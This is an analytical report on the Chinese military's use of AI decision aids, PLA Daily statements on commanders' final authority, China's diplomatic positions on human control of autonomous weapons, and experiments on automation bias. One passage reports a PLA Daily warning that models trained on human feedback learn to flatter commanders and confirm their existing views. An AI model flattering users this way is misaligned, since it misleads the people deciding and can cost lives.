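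Computing power may also be a constraint. Сизов cites Bloomberg reporting that at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Once trained, a battalion's software can run on modest equipment, so a chip shortage would probably hinder the development of large models more than their use in the field.

### Early or advanced

The main evidence that adoption is advanced is Norinco's system, which linked sensors, planning and strikes in a PLA exercise. The NUDT team had also put its software into a command platform by the time its paper appeared. Because of publication delays and secrecy, the PLA probably has tools that outsiders haven't heard of. An analyst who waits for public proof of routine use could easily notice it a year or more late.

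What Chinese institutions say they need suggests that adoption is still early. NUDT's decision laboratory was still looking for better ways to label data in September 2026, and in July the *PLA Daily* published an article calling for a leap in intelligent command and control. Probasco and colleagues, who have read a large number of PLA tenders, recommend continued monitoring to "identify early signs of operational deployment". Nouwens cautions that there is too little reliable information to measure accurately how far AI has spread through the PLA's forces.

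The second case is stronger for the joint headquarters that would run a large war. The published tests of command software are simulations, and the best evidence from exercises concerns strikes by a single system, which is an easier problem than coordinating several services across a theatre. The PLA may well be much further along in narrow tasks such as tracking targets from drone video. Those tasks come before the commander's decision, so software could already be shaping what some officers see, even if no Chinese general has an AI system that does the work of a chief of staff.

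## What the military's newspaper says about who decides

Writers in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, regularly say that when a headquarters uses AI, software may sort data and draft options, but the commander should make the final decision and answer for it. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, measured how often this principle appears in the newspaper. He also used it to challenge a group of American researchers who suspect that China's leaders want software to make up for officers they don't trust.

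### How often the promise appears

Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. He searched their full text for Chinese terms related to AI, command and party control, which left about 57,000 articles. He then looked for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a person the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

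| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentisation or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles that assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a percentage of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

The percentage in the last row shows that most of the increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI. If that percentage had stayed at its 2018 level, Lim would have found about 117 assertions of the commander's authority in 2025. Lim found about 36 more than that, which suggests that writers also asserted the commander's authority somewhat more often relative to their coverage of AI.

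Even that smaller increase is uncertain, because the two counts come from differently defined sets of articles. The first row includes any article that mentions unmanned systems, such as a report on a mine-clearing robot. Lim drew the second from a narrower group that links AI to command. The narrower group would make a better denominator, but he reports only that it "roughly tripled". The share of its articles that make the promise rose by about 13 per cent if the group grew exactly threefold, but didn't rise at all if it grew 3.4-fold.

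The keyword method adds to the uncertainty. Phrases such as "human-in-the-loop" may have become more common since 2018, so the search could find more articles from 2025 even if writers expressed the same idea just as often in both years. If the search missed just 14 articles from 2018, the percentages for the two years would be about equal.

A keyword search can also count an article as promising human control when it only discusses whether people should stay in the loop. In a 2019 article, Yuan Yun and colleagues reserved strategy for people but gave AI command authority over some tactical actions, and a search might count that as a promise of human control. Lim gives no count of articles that favour delegation. He says his figures show how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways, and are not a close reading of every article.

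The counts do support his more modest claim that enthusiasm for AI hasn't crowded out the promise.

### What the articles argue

On New Year's Eve 2024, the newspaper published one of the clearest versions of the promise to keep humans in control. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a syndicated South China Morning Post report, the article rejected replacing commanders with AI because AI lacks self-awareness. It said human commanders can respond creatively to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within limits its algorithms set in advance. In the article's view, machines should analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders should make the final decisions, partly to guard against errors in software whose workings nobody can inspect.

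The article also used the phrase "humans plan and AI executes", which is compatible with autonomous weapons. A commander could plan an attack on a group of ships and let missiles choose among them, since choosing targets could count as executing the plan. But the article added that even advanced missile-defence systems typically rely on a human operator for the final decision. Yuan and colleagues had listed missile defence among the tasks in which AI should hold command authority, so the newspaper has published both views.

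Three weeks later, the newspaper ran a much less confident article about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) accept that AGI would make fewer mistakes than people and could reduce miscalculation. But they warn that it could make leaders overconfident, and that if it favoured the attacker, the best defence might be to strike first. Both work at the PLA college that built the AI commander confined to a laboratory. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system.

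Rong and Hu write that denying AGI the authority to fire weapons would greatly weaken its value as a deterrent, but granting that authority would put human lives in the hands of machines. They don't resolve this dilemma, though they later state that AI must remain subject to human control. They also repeat the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that computers don't need killer robots, because they could get people to pull the trigger. That risk applies directly to decision aids, and a rule that reserves the final decision for people would not prevent it, because in Harari's scenario a person still gives the order.

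The newspaper described a similar danger on 9 June 2026, in the article on AI models that flatter their users. Liu reports that the article attributed the flattery to how developers train the models, including their use of human feedback. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer the ones that agree with them, the model can learn to agree even with obvious mistakes. The article warned that such models could create "information cocoons", confirming what a commander had already decided and leaving out the alternatives. It said this would lead to more miscalculations, casualties and collateral damage.

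In the ship example, a commander might tell a language model that the merged track looks like a destroyer and ask for an assessment. A flattering model would list the evidence for a destroyer and leave out the possibility of a ferry. The commander would still make the final decision, but on evidence selected to please him. The concern extends beyond China. Jonathan Kwik's *Digital yes-men* (Asser Institute, 2025) recommends better design and better training for military users.

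The newspaper published similar doubts in November. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in intelligentised command, accepts in its summary that AI has made the battlefield more transparent, but argues that uncertainty has moved into every link of the chain of command, where it is harder to see. The fusion error in the ship example is a case of this, since the merged track looks more certain than the two reports behind it.

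### Why responsibility matters so much

Articles in the *PLA Daily* give two kinds of reason for keeping a person in charge. One, which Wang Ronghui also gave, is that machines lack human abilities such as creativity. The other is that only a person can bear responsibility. Lim cites a 2025 article arguing that AI cannot settle who holds authority and responsibility in command, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. A December 2026 article, *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, gives both reasons. According to its summary, algorithms are good at fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing large amounts of information, while people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility.

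The argument from responsibility would still apply if software became better than officers at planning a battle. But it sets a low standard for human control, because it only requires someone to be responsible for the decision. An officer can be responsible for a list of 200 targets without having examined them, so a military could fully follow the principle while its commanders approved almost everything their software recommended.

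The writers also seldom appeal to politics. Lim finds that articles defending human command use operational language, about the commander and the battlefield, well over 20 times as often as the language of party control. Chen, by contrast, attributed the AI commander's confinement to the party's monopoly over the use of force. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, since professional responsibility and party control overlap in the PLA. An article about a commander's duties may also be defending the standing of professional officers against algorithms or political interference.

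### Whether AI is meant to replace distrusted officers

In *China's AI Arsenal*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) write that China's political and military leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. They say the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision aids as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". They worry that relying too heavily on computer analysis could lead the PLA to misread military and diplomatic signals.

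Their evidence comes from thousands of procurement requests, which show what units want more clearly than why they want it. A theatre command might order the same planning software to help a good staff work faster or to make up for not having one.

Lim replies that writers in the military's newspaper almost never support replacing commanders with software, and have insisted on the commander's authority since at least 2018. He agrees with much of the essay, including its account of what the PLA is building, and he too thinks Xi hopes machines will compensate for the officers Xi has removed. But Lim argues that if software is replacing weak commanders, someone is imposing that policy against the military's stated position, which is a reason to doubt that it will succeed.

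The newspaper's articles are weak evidence that the military is resisting Xi. The newspaper belongs to the Commission, which Xi chairs, and Lim himself says nothing appears in it without institutional authorisation. Xi's own office could have approved the articles to reassure officers that they were not about to lose their authority.

Lim also takes the long vacancies at the top of the PLA as a sign that Xi can tolerate losing experienced commanders. But Xi could tolerate that loss without trusting software. Lim acknowledges that Xi may regard the Commission as increasingly ceremonial because authority over operations already passes through Xi and his personal staff.

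The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different ways a machine could replace people. The newspaper's writers reject giving a machine the commander's formal authority. *China's AI Arsenal* focuses more on officers relying on software in place of their own judgement. In the ship example, the commander could keep the sole right to order an attack but stop asking his staff for an independent assessment, because the software's was ready sooner. He would still decide, as the newspaper's writers require, but the software would have replaced the people best placed to notice its mistake. None of the 153 articles from 2025 is evidence against that possibility.

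### How false reports could mislead the software

Lim's second argument is that the purges could distort the information the software receives. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear in a purge have a reason to send only good news up the chain of command. If a unit exaggerates its readiness, a decision aid that uses its report will treat the exaggeration as fact. Other writers had already warned that the purges could leave Xi misinformed. Lim adds that AI could make the problem worse by turning dishonest reports into recommendations that look objective.

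Suppose an operation needs 20 working missile launchers. If brigades report that 90 per cent of their launchers are serviceable, planning software will assign 23. If the true figure is 60 per cent, only about 14 will work. The damage is greater if some brigades are more honest than others. The software will rank a brigade that truthfully reports 70 per cent below one that reports 90 per cent but really has 60, so it will choose the worse brigade.

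Software that relies on sensors is less exposed. A program that recognises submarines from sonar recordings doesn't depend on what a brigade claims about its launchers. Lim therefore applies his argument mainly to decision aids that use readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. In the ship example, fusion and identification depend on a drone and a satellite, but ranking the coastal battery against aircraft and a submarine depends partly on what their crews report about themselves.

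Sensor data is less exposed to false reporting, but people still label the recordings that train a recognition model and report how well it performed in an exercise. If they exaggerate its accuracy, headquarters may trust it too much even though no frightened officer has altered the data. The enemy can also deceive the sensors.

Lim shows that officers have a motive to misreport, but he gives no example of a false report entering a PLA decision aid. The PLA could also rely less on officers' honesty, for instance by having launchers transmit their own fault records. Leaders who distrust their officers would have a strong reason to fund this.

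### What the newspaper leaves out

The newspaper's writers discuss bad data in some technical detail. They warn, for example, that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with training data or data quality. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. The writers also discuss dishonesty, and the term "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared 6 times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

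But Lim found no article that connected the two by discussing whether officers' fear of punishment could corrupt the data military AI depends on. Several combinations of search terms turned up only articles about civilian statistical fraud, manipulation by adversaries and technical flaws in datasets. Writers in the *PLA Daily* can therefore warn about software that flatters a commander, but they apparently don't discuss how flattery from his subordinates could affect the software.

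This silence may mean that military professionals see the problem but cannot publish it, since an article that blamed the purges for dishonest reporting would amount to criticism of Xi's own campaign. Or they may not have connected the purges with dishonest reporting. Lim says it is impossible to tell from open sources which is true.

The first explanation seems more likely for at least part of the problem, because China's leaders clearly know that units lie. Lim points out that the Commission's disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against faking combat readiness or inventing training results. An officer who had read those rules could easily wonder where such results end up.

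Lim argues that the newspaper's silence about false reports matters even if censorship is the only reason for it, because a military cannot use a newspaper to debate or train against a problem the newspaper is not allowed to mention. But PLA engineers could still discuss false reports in classified meetings or internal journals. A keyword search could also miss a writer who raised the subject indirectly through, say, a story about a foreign army or an old campaign.

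### An authorised position

Lim treats the newspaper's articles as evidence of what the PLA has publicly committed itself to, without assuming that it is sincere. Articles in official newspapers are also used to teach. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) is part of a series that the navy's newspaper published to help naval personnel understand intelligentised warfare. The series shows what the navy wanted them to learn, but not whether they believed it.

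The authorised position also includes a strong push to adopt AI. An April 2026 commentary in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, called it "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to embrace the technology, according to the South China Morning Post summary in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (Loosley, 2026). *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), which the newspaper published in October, opens with a quotation from Friedrich Engels saying that once technical advances come into military use, they force changes in the way armies fight, often against the commander's will. The quotation is a striking choice because the newspaper repeatedly promises commanders the final decision.

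Specialist journals may give a better idea of the range of opinion that the PLA permits, though they don't show what happens in a command post either. According to RAND (2026), Wang and colleagues gathered more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals for their study of PLA thinking. In one such journal, Major General Zhu called for AI to automate decisions in real time, a position that the newspaper seems unlikely to take as its official line.

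An officer who rejected a program's advice could still defend himself by citing years of *PLA Daily* articles that say the decision was his. But a newspaper article isn't an order, and if his decision turned out badly, a military inspector would be free to ignore the articles.

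## What China has promised about human control, and whether it covers decision aids

Since 2018 China has told other governments that people should control weapons that use AI. Its most specific statements concern autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons. An officer who orders a conventional missile strike because software recommended it is using neither, so those statements would not apply to him. A few broader statements might, but they are short and not legally binding, and they don't specify what he must know or check before he approves the strike.

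### Five tests for an unacceptable weapon

China set out its position in a working paper for the CCW expert group in April 2018. A working paper records a government's view and binds nobody, including the government that wrote it. China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it carries enough of a payload to kill;
- no human intervenes in or controls its work at any point during the task;
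- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target;
- it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities that people did not expect.

That month China's delegation also said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. This was a small concession, because hardly any weapon that an armed force would want has all five characteristics in the definition.

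In a second working paper in 2022, China used the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It added a category of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but always remain under human control. China explained this control mainly as reliability and people's ability to manage the weapon safely and suspend it at any time. An acceptable weapon must also comply with the laws of war, for example by distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

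A weapon counts as unacceptable only if it meets all five tests. Suppose a missile circles over a strait and attacks any ship it recognises as an enemy destroyer, while an operator on shore can order it to abort. It is lethal, and it may operate without human intervention. But the operator can stop it, it attacks only one type of ship, and its software doesn't change in flight. It therefore fails three of the five tests, although it is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The fourth test, which requires a weapon to attack regardless of target, is especially hard to meet. The laws of war already prohibit attacks that don't distinguish military from civilian targets, and such a weapon might also hit Chinese ships.

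Some weapons would also fit neither category. If the same missile had no radio link after launch, it would not be "acceptable", because nobody could suspend it, but it would not be "unacceptable" either, because it would still attack only destroyers. How China treated such weapons would matter more in practice than its ban on the extreme case.

Neither paper covers the attack in the ship example, because the commander orders it. Even if the planning software approved the attack by itself, China could argue that the system was acceptable as long as an officer could switch it off.

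### Statements about military AI in general

In December 2021 China presented a position paper on military AI at a CCW review conference. The subject was broad enough to include decision aids, but the passage on human control again concerned weapons. China called on countries to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and ensure that people could stop them at any time. It also called for human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, training for operators, and people to bear final responsibility.

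These were recommendations to all governments. When China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented the paper, he said that "countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post. China presumably counts itself among the great powers, but a recommendation to everyone is weaker than a pledge about the PLA because it gives no Chinese headquarters a specific duty.

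China used broader wording in October 2025, in a statement to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. According to the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its representative urged all parties to minimise the risks of military AI and "ensure the use of AI is safe, reliable and controllable". This could apply to the planning software, since ranking ways to attack a ship is a use of AI. But software that only gives advice easily meets the "controllable" standard, because a commander can always ignore a recommendation or switch off the program, even if in practice he never does.

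China's arms control white paper of November 2025 is also a statement of national policy, which the government can revise without consulting anyone.

In February 2026, Chinese diplomats returned to the older wording at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the foreign ministry's account of remarks by Li Chijiang, who led the delegation. He called for countries to "ensure that relevant weapon systems always remain under human control" but did not explain which weapons are relevant. He presented this as part of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", a phrase that could include decision aids. He also said China would keep advancing the intelligentisation of its armed forces, so Beijing evidently sees no conflict between that and human control.

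China came closest to addressing decision aids directly in March 2026, when its defence ministry warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions". The warning is relevant to decision aids because they influence decisions, but "excessively" implies that some influence is acceptable, and the phrase sets no limit. "War decisions" could mean only the choice to start or end a war, or it could include every strike. The warning also did not commit China to preventing such influence.

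### The decision to use nuclear weapons

When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political rather than a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. It does not cover the ship example, because the missile in that example is conventional.

It would also allow software to play a large part in a nuclear crisis. Suppose a program analysed early-warning data, rated an attack as probable and recommended retaliation. If Xi approved the recommendation within five minutes, a human would have made the decision, and the statement does not specify what he should have been able to check first.

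A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 goes further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. These systems carry warnings as well as orders, so the demand covers some of the information behind a decision. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. China did not, but it may have abstained, as the UN's summary does not name the abstaining countries.

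### Three summits on responsible military AI

The A Coruña summit was the third in a series that began in The Hague in February 2023. At the first, China, the United States and dozens of other countries endorsed a "call to action". They recognised that AI can shape decision-making, and said they would work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI.

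This text fits decision aids better than any other China has accepted. But it concerns responsibility, and a commander can be responsible for a decision without having checked the software's output.

China did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a declaration, according to Geopolitechs. China and the United States declined to sign.

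Geopolitechs also summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*. In his account, China doubted vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the declaration would entrench the advantage of Western countries that had developed the technology earlier. He also said that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own military AI. He thought the difficulty of checking compliance had discouraged both powers. Because the party's Beijing committee runs the newspaper, his account probably reflects acceptable opinion in Beijing, but it is not the government's own explanation.

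Jin's account suggests that China still accepts the principle of human control but doesn't want other countries to write the rules. That may have been why it followed one endorsement with two refusals, rather than a retreat from the principle itself. His point about needing room to deploy is more troubling for anyone who hopes to extend the principle to decision aids, because the PLA badly wants these systems and is still trying to build them.

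### China's votes at the United Nations

China has been more consistent in the General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote and are not binding. It has repeatedly abstained on resolutions about autonomous weapons.

| Resolution | Votes against | Abstentions | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee vote) | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
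| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 5 | 5 | Did not oppose or abstain |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 9 | 44 | Did not oppose |

China abstained in the 2023 vote, according to the United Nations account and a list from Human Rights Watch (2024).

China says the CCW is the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons, which could explain some of these abstentions. The 2024 resolution, for example, set up consultations outside the CCW. The explanation works less well for 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), that year's resolution ordered no further consultations of this kind and instead called on the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". China could have voted for it if its only concern had been to protect the CCW.

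China's caution about a treaty fits the 2025 vote better. In its October 2025 statement, China supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", which commits it to very little unless it says what would make them mature.

The resolution on AI in the military domain is the most relevant to decision aids because it covers more than weapons. China did not oppose it or abstain, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. But the resolution mainly arranged informal exchanges among governments in Geneva, and supporting it would not commit the PLA to anything about how it runs its command posts.

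### What China accepted in Geneva

China accepted the final report of the CCW expert group on 4 September 2026. This is more significant than its abstentions in New York because a single government can block a text in the group. The report contains "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which the group developed over three years in 30 days of formal meetings.

Most of the visible resistance to strong wording came from countries other than China. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026), a disarmament campaigner's account of the March session, describes the American delegation rejecting the term "human control" and proposing "good faith human judgement and care". On the last day of the September session, Reuters reported that opposition from the United States and Russia had put an agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts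 over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the previous morning's meeting, shows how the chair tried to save it. He had deleted one paragraph because some delegations considered "shall" to be treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He had also softened a requirement about understanding autonomous weapons. He explained that it is difficult to ensure that people understand such a weapon, so the new text required only that it "can be understood". The difference would also matter for a decision aid, because an engineer might be able to work out in a week why the ship software merged two reports even if the commander who had to act on the result could not.

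Fifteen delegations gave their first reactions that morning. China was not among them, but at least eight more delegations were still waiting to speak. The chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening, so China's part in the final bargaining over them is not on the public record.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a week later at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records him saying that the elements include a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. If he was following the agreed wording closely, "human" now describes only the judgement, which may have been meant to get around the American objection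 to "human control".

In a brief statement at the same meeting, China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and called for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. That phrase was compatible with both Austria's wish for a mandate to negotiate a treaty and Russia's argument that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control.

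The members made that choice at the review conference, which ran from 16 November into the early hours of the 21st. The month before, 163 states had called for negotiations in a First Committee resolution, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations to the conference. It agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A treaty is still possible, because the experts may recommend making the accord a binding protocol, Anews reports.

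Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the plan for binding rules, which about 100 countries supported. It does not mention China. This omission isn't evidence that China was ready to negotiate, because one objection was enough to stop the plan and three countries had already objected. China could keep saying that it would support a treaty at the right time without deciding whether that time had come. If the American and Russian positions softened before 2028, China's position would become much clearer.

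None of this would bring decision aids under international rules. The elements concern lethal autonomous weapons, and by preferring the CCW, China keeps the discussion in a forum whose expert group was set up to address those weapons. In a November working paper, China (2025) called the convention "a crucial platform" for work on autonomous weapons. Governments would have to widen the group's mandate, again by consensus, before it could write rules for decision aids.

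### The texts applied to the ship strike

The next table shows whether each text covers two versions of the ship example. In the first, the commander approves the strike the software recommends. In the second, the software approves the strike by itself and the missile battery fires. "Covered" means only that the text applies, not that the strike would violate it.

| Text | Commander approves | Software approves | Reason |
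|---|---|---|---|
| Working papers, 2018 and 2022 | Not covered | Arguably covered | The 2022 paper requires acceptable autonomous weapons to be under human control |
| Position paper, 2021 | Arguably covered | Covered | The subject is military AI, but the passage on control concerns weapons |
| Summit call to action, 2023 | Covered | Covered | It concerns human responsibility for decisions made with AI |
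| Xi–Biden statement, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | The missile is conventional |
| First Committee statement, 2025 | Arguably covered | Covered | It concerns the "use of AI" in general |
| A Coruña statement, 2026 | Arguably covered | Covered | "Human-centered" military AI is broad, but the call for control concerns weapons |
| Defence ministry warning, 2026 | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | A single strike may or may not be a "war decision" |
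| Expert group's elements, 2026 | Not covered | Covered | They concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention |

The two middle columns differ most for the expert group's elements, the most detailed of the eight texts and the only one produced by years of negotiation. Most of the texts that might cover the first version are a sentence or two in a general statement.

A headquarters could therefore automate every step before the commander's approval and remain consistent with nearly everything China has said abroad. Chinese diplomats could truthfully say that the missile battery was under human control, because no missile would launch without an officer's order. The 2023 call to action, the only text that clearly applies, would require that somebody be accountable for the strike.

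### Whether "human control" could include advice

China's promises can arguably be read more broadly, as a commitment to keep people's judgement involved in the use of force. A promise to keep weapons under human control would be almost pointless if the person in control knew only the information a machine had selected. On this reading, software that replaces human judgement defeats the purpose of the promise, even if it cannot fire a weapon.

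The PLA's theory of war supports the view that China's promise covers decision aids, because it treats sensors, headquarters and weapons as parts of one system. If a missile battery is only one part of a weapon system that also includes the fusion software, keeping "relevant weapon systems" under human control would mean controlling the software too. China's more recent statements also support this view. Its diplomats now speak of "human-centered" military AI, and the defence ministry's warning was about decisions.

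The drafting history counts against the broader reading, because the limits in China's commitments are probably deliberate. China has had several opportunities to promise human control of military decisions in general, but its diplomats have repeatedly used the phrase "weapon systems". The Xi–Biden statement shows that Beijing can promise human control of a decision, but it limited that promise to nuclear weapons. The cumulative tests of 2018 and 2022 also suggest that the drafters wanted to prohibit as little as possible.

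The military's newspaper comes closer to covering decision aids when it says that commanders must make the final decision. But that statement is addressed to Chinese officers, and other governments cannot hold China to a newspaper article.

The broader reading is therefore a reasonable account of what China's stated principles imply, but it is weak evidence that China has already accepted a limit on decision aids. To test this reading, another government could ask China whether "human control" requires the officer who approves a strike to have the time and information to check the software's recommendation. The AI dialogue that China and the United States agreed to in May 2026 would be a suitable place to ask, though the United States would have to be ready to answer the same question.

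### How American policy compares

US policy has a similar gap, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not cover software that recommends targets. Unlike China's statements, the directive refers to human judgment and does not use the phrase "human control".

In 2023 the United States promoted a political declaration on responsible military AI that covered decision-support systems as well as weapons and called for training to help personnel avoid automation bias. Dozens of countries endorsed it, but China did not. The declaration is not legally binding either, but it is more useful for the ship example than anything China has proposed, because it addresses the danger that the commander will trust the software too readily.

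American diplomacy has since moved away from international limits. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States also voted against the demand for human control of nuclear command systems, although Biden had agreed with Xi a year earlier that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

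The American debate about these limits now extends to contracts with AI companies. Varella quotes the reported wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, under which the company's system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The restriction depends partly on a policy that the department can change, and it doesn't limit the system's use for advice.

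On the public record, China is more willing to use the term "human control" than the United States, which is more willing to oppose it openly. This makes China look stricter than it is. Its 2022 definition of an unacceptable weapon would permit most autonomous weapons either country is likely to build.

The two sides also describe control differently. In their glossary for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the American experts emphasised what operators know, while China's 2022 paper emphasised whether people can suspend the weapon at any time. The comparison is uneven because unofficial experts wrote the American glossary, while the Chinese paper is a government position. Even in the dialogue, the two sides did not produce a shared definition.

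Being able to stop a weapon is useful even to an operator who understands little about how it works, since he can abort when something looks wrong. The same power is much less useful to someone who relies on advice. The commander in the ship example could have cancelled the strike at any moment before the battery fired, but he had no reason to, because the merged track on his screen looked exactly like a destroyer.

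## Whether a commander who approves a machine's advice is in control

China can say that a missile battery is under human control because it fires only when an officer gives the order. When software advises the officer, that claim depends on his refusing when the software is wrong. If he approves good and bad recommendations alike, his approval delays the launches but doesn't change which missiles are fired.

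Rejecting all of a machine's advice would be no better than approving all of it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the American Patriot air-defence system, and crews' habit of leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. The ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Researchers call the tendency to reject a machine's output *algorithm aversion*. A commander in control has to be able to tell good advice from bad to avoid both errors.

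### What experiments have found

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest relevant experiment, on 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published it in a journal in 2024. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

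People's willingness to follow the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Those with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

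About 1,000 of the participants were Chinese adults from the general public who lived in cities. The main analysis pools all nine countries, so it gives no separate rate for China.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

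The gap is large, but military training may not be the cause. During practice, the civilians identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, about the same as guessing, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that difference in skill. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what made the cadets more careful.

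The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, in 44.4 per cent of the easier AI rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they apparently include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and kept the answer when the AI agreed. The AI was right in only about half of the easier rounds, so the reported rate would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

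Three features of the experiment make approval look safer than it would be in a headquarters:

- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that search for software flaws, summarises research on people showing that this order reduces over-reliance. A commander usually sees the recommendation first.
- The measure of automation bias excludes the harder rounds, in which the picture hid a feature that participants needed. The commander in the ship example was in that position, because nothing on his screen suggested a ferry.
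- The experiment could not measure what people miss when software gives no warning. In the ship example, the real destroyer had turned off its radar and gone another way, and no alert told anyone to look for it.

### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

The best evidence against the view that officers simply rubber-stamp a machine's advice comes from two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) describes the experiments, which used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Its abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

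*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information eliminated the difference. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the original difference, and he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

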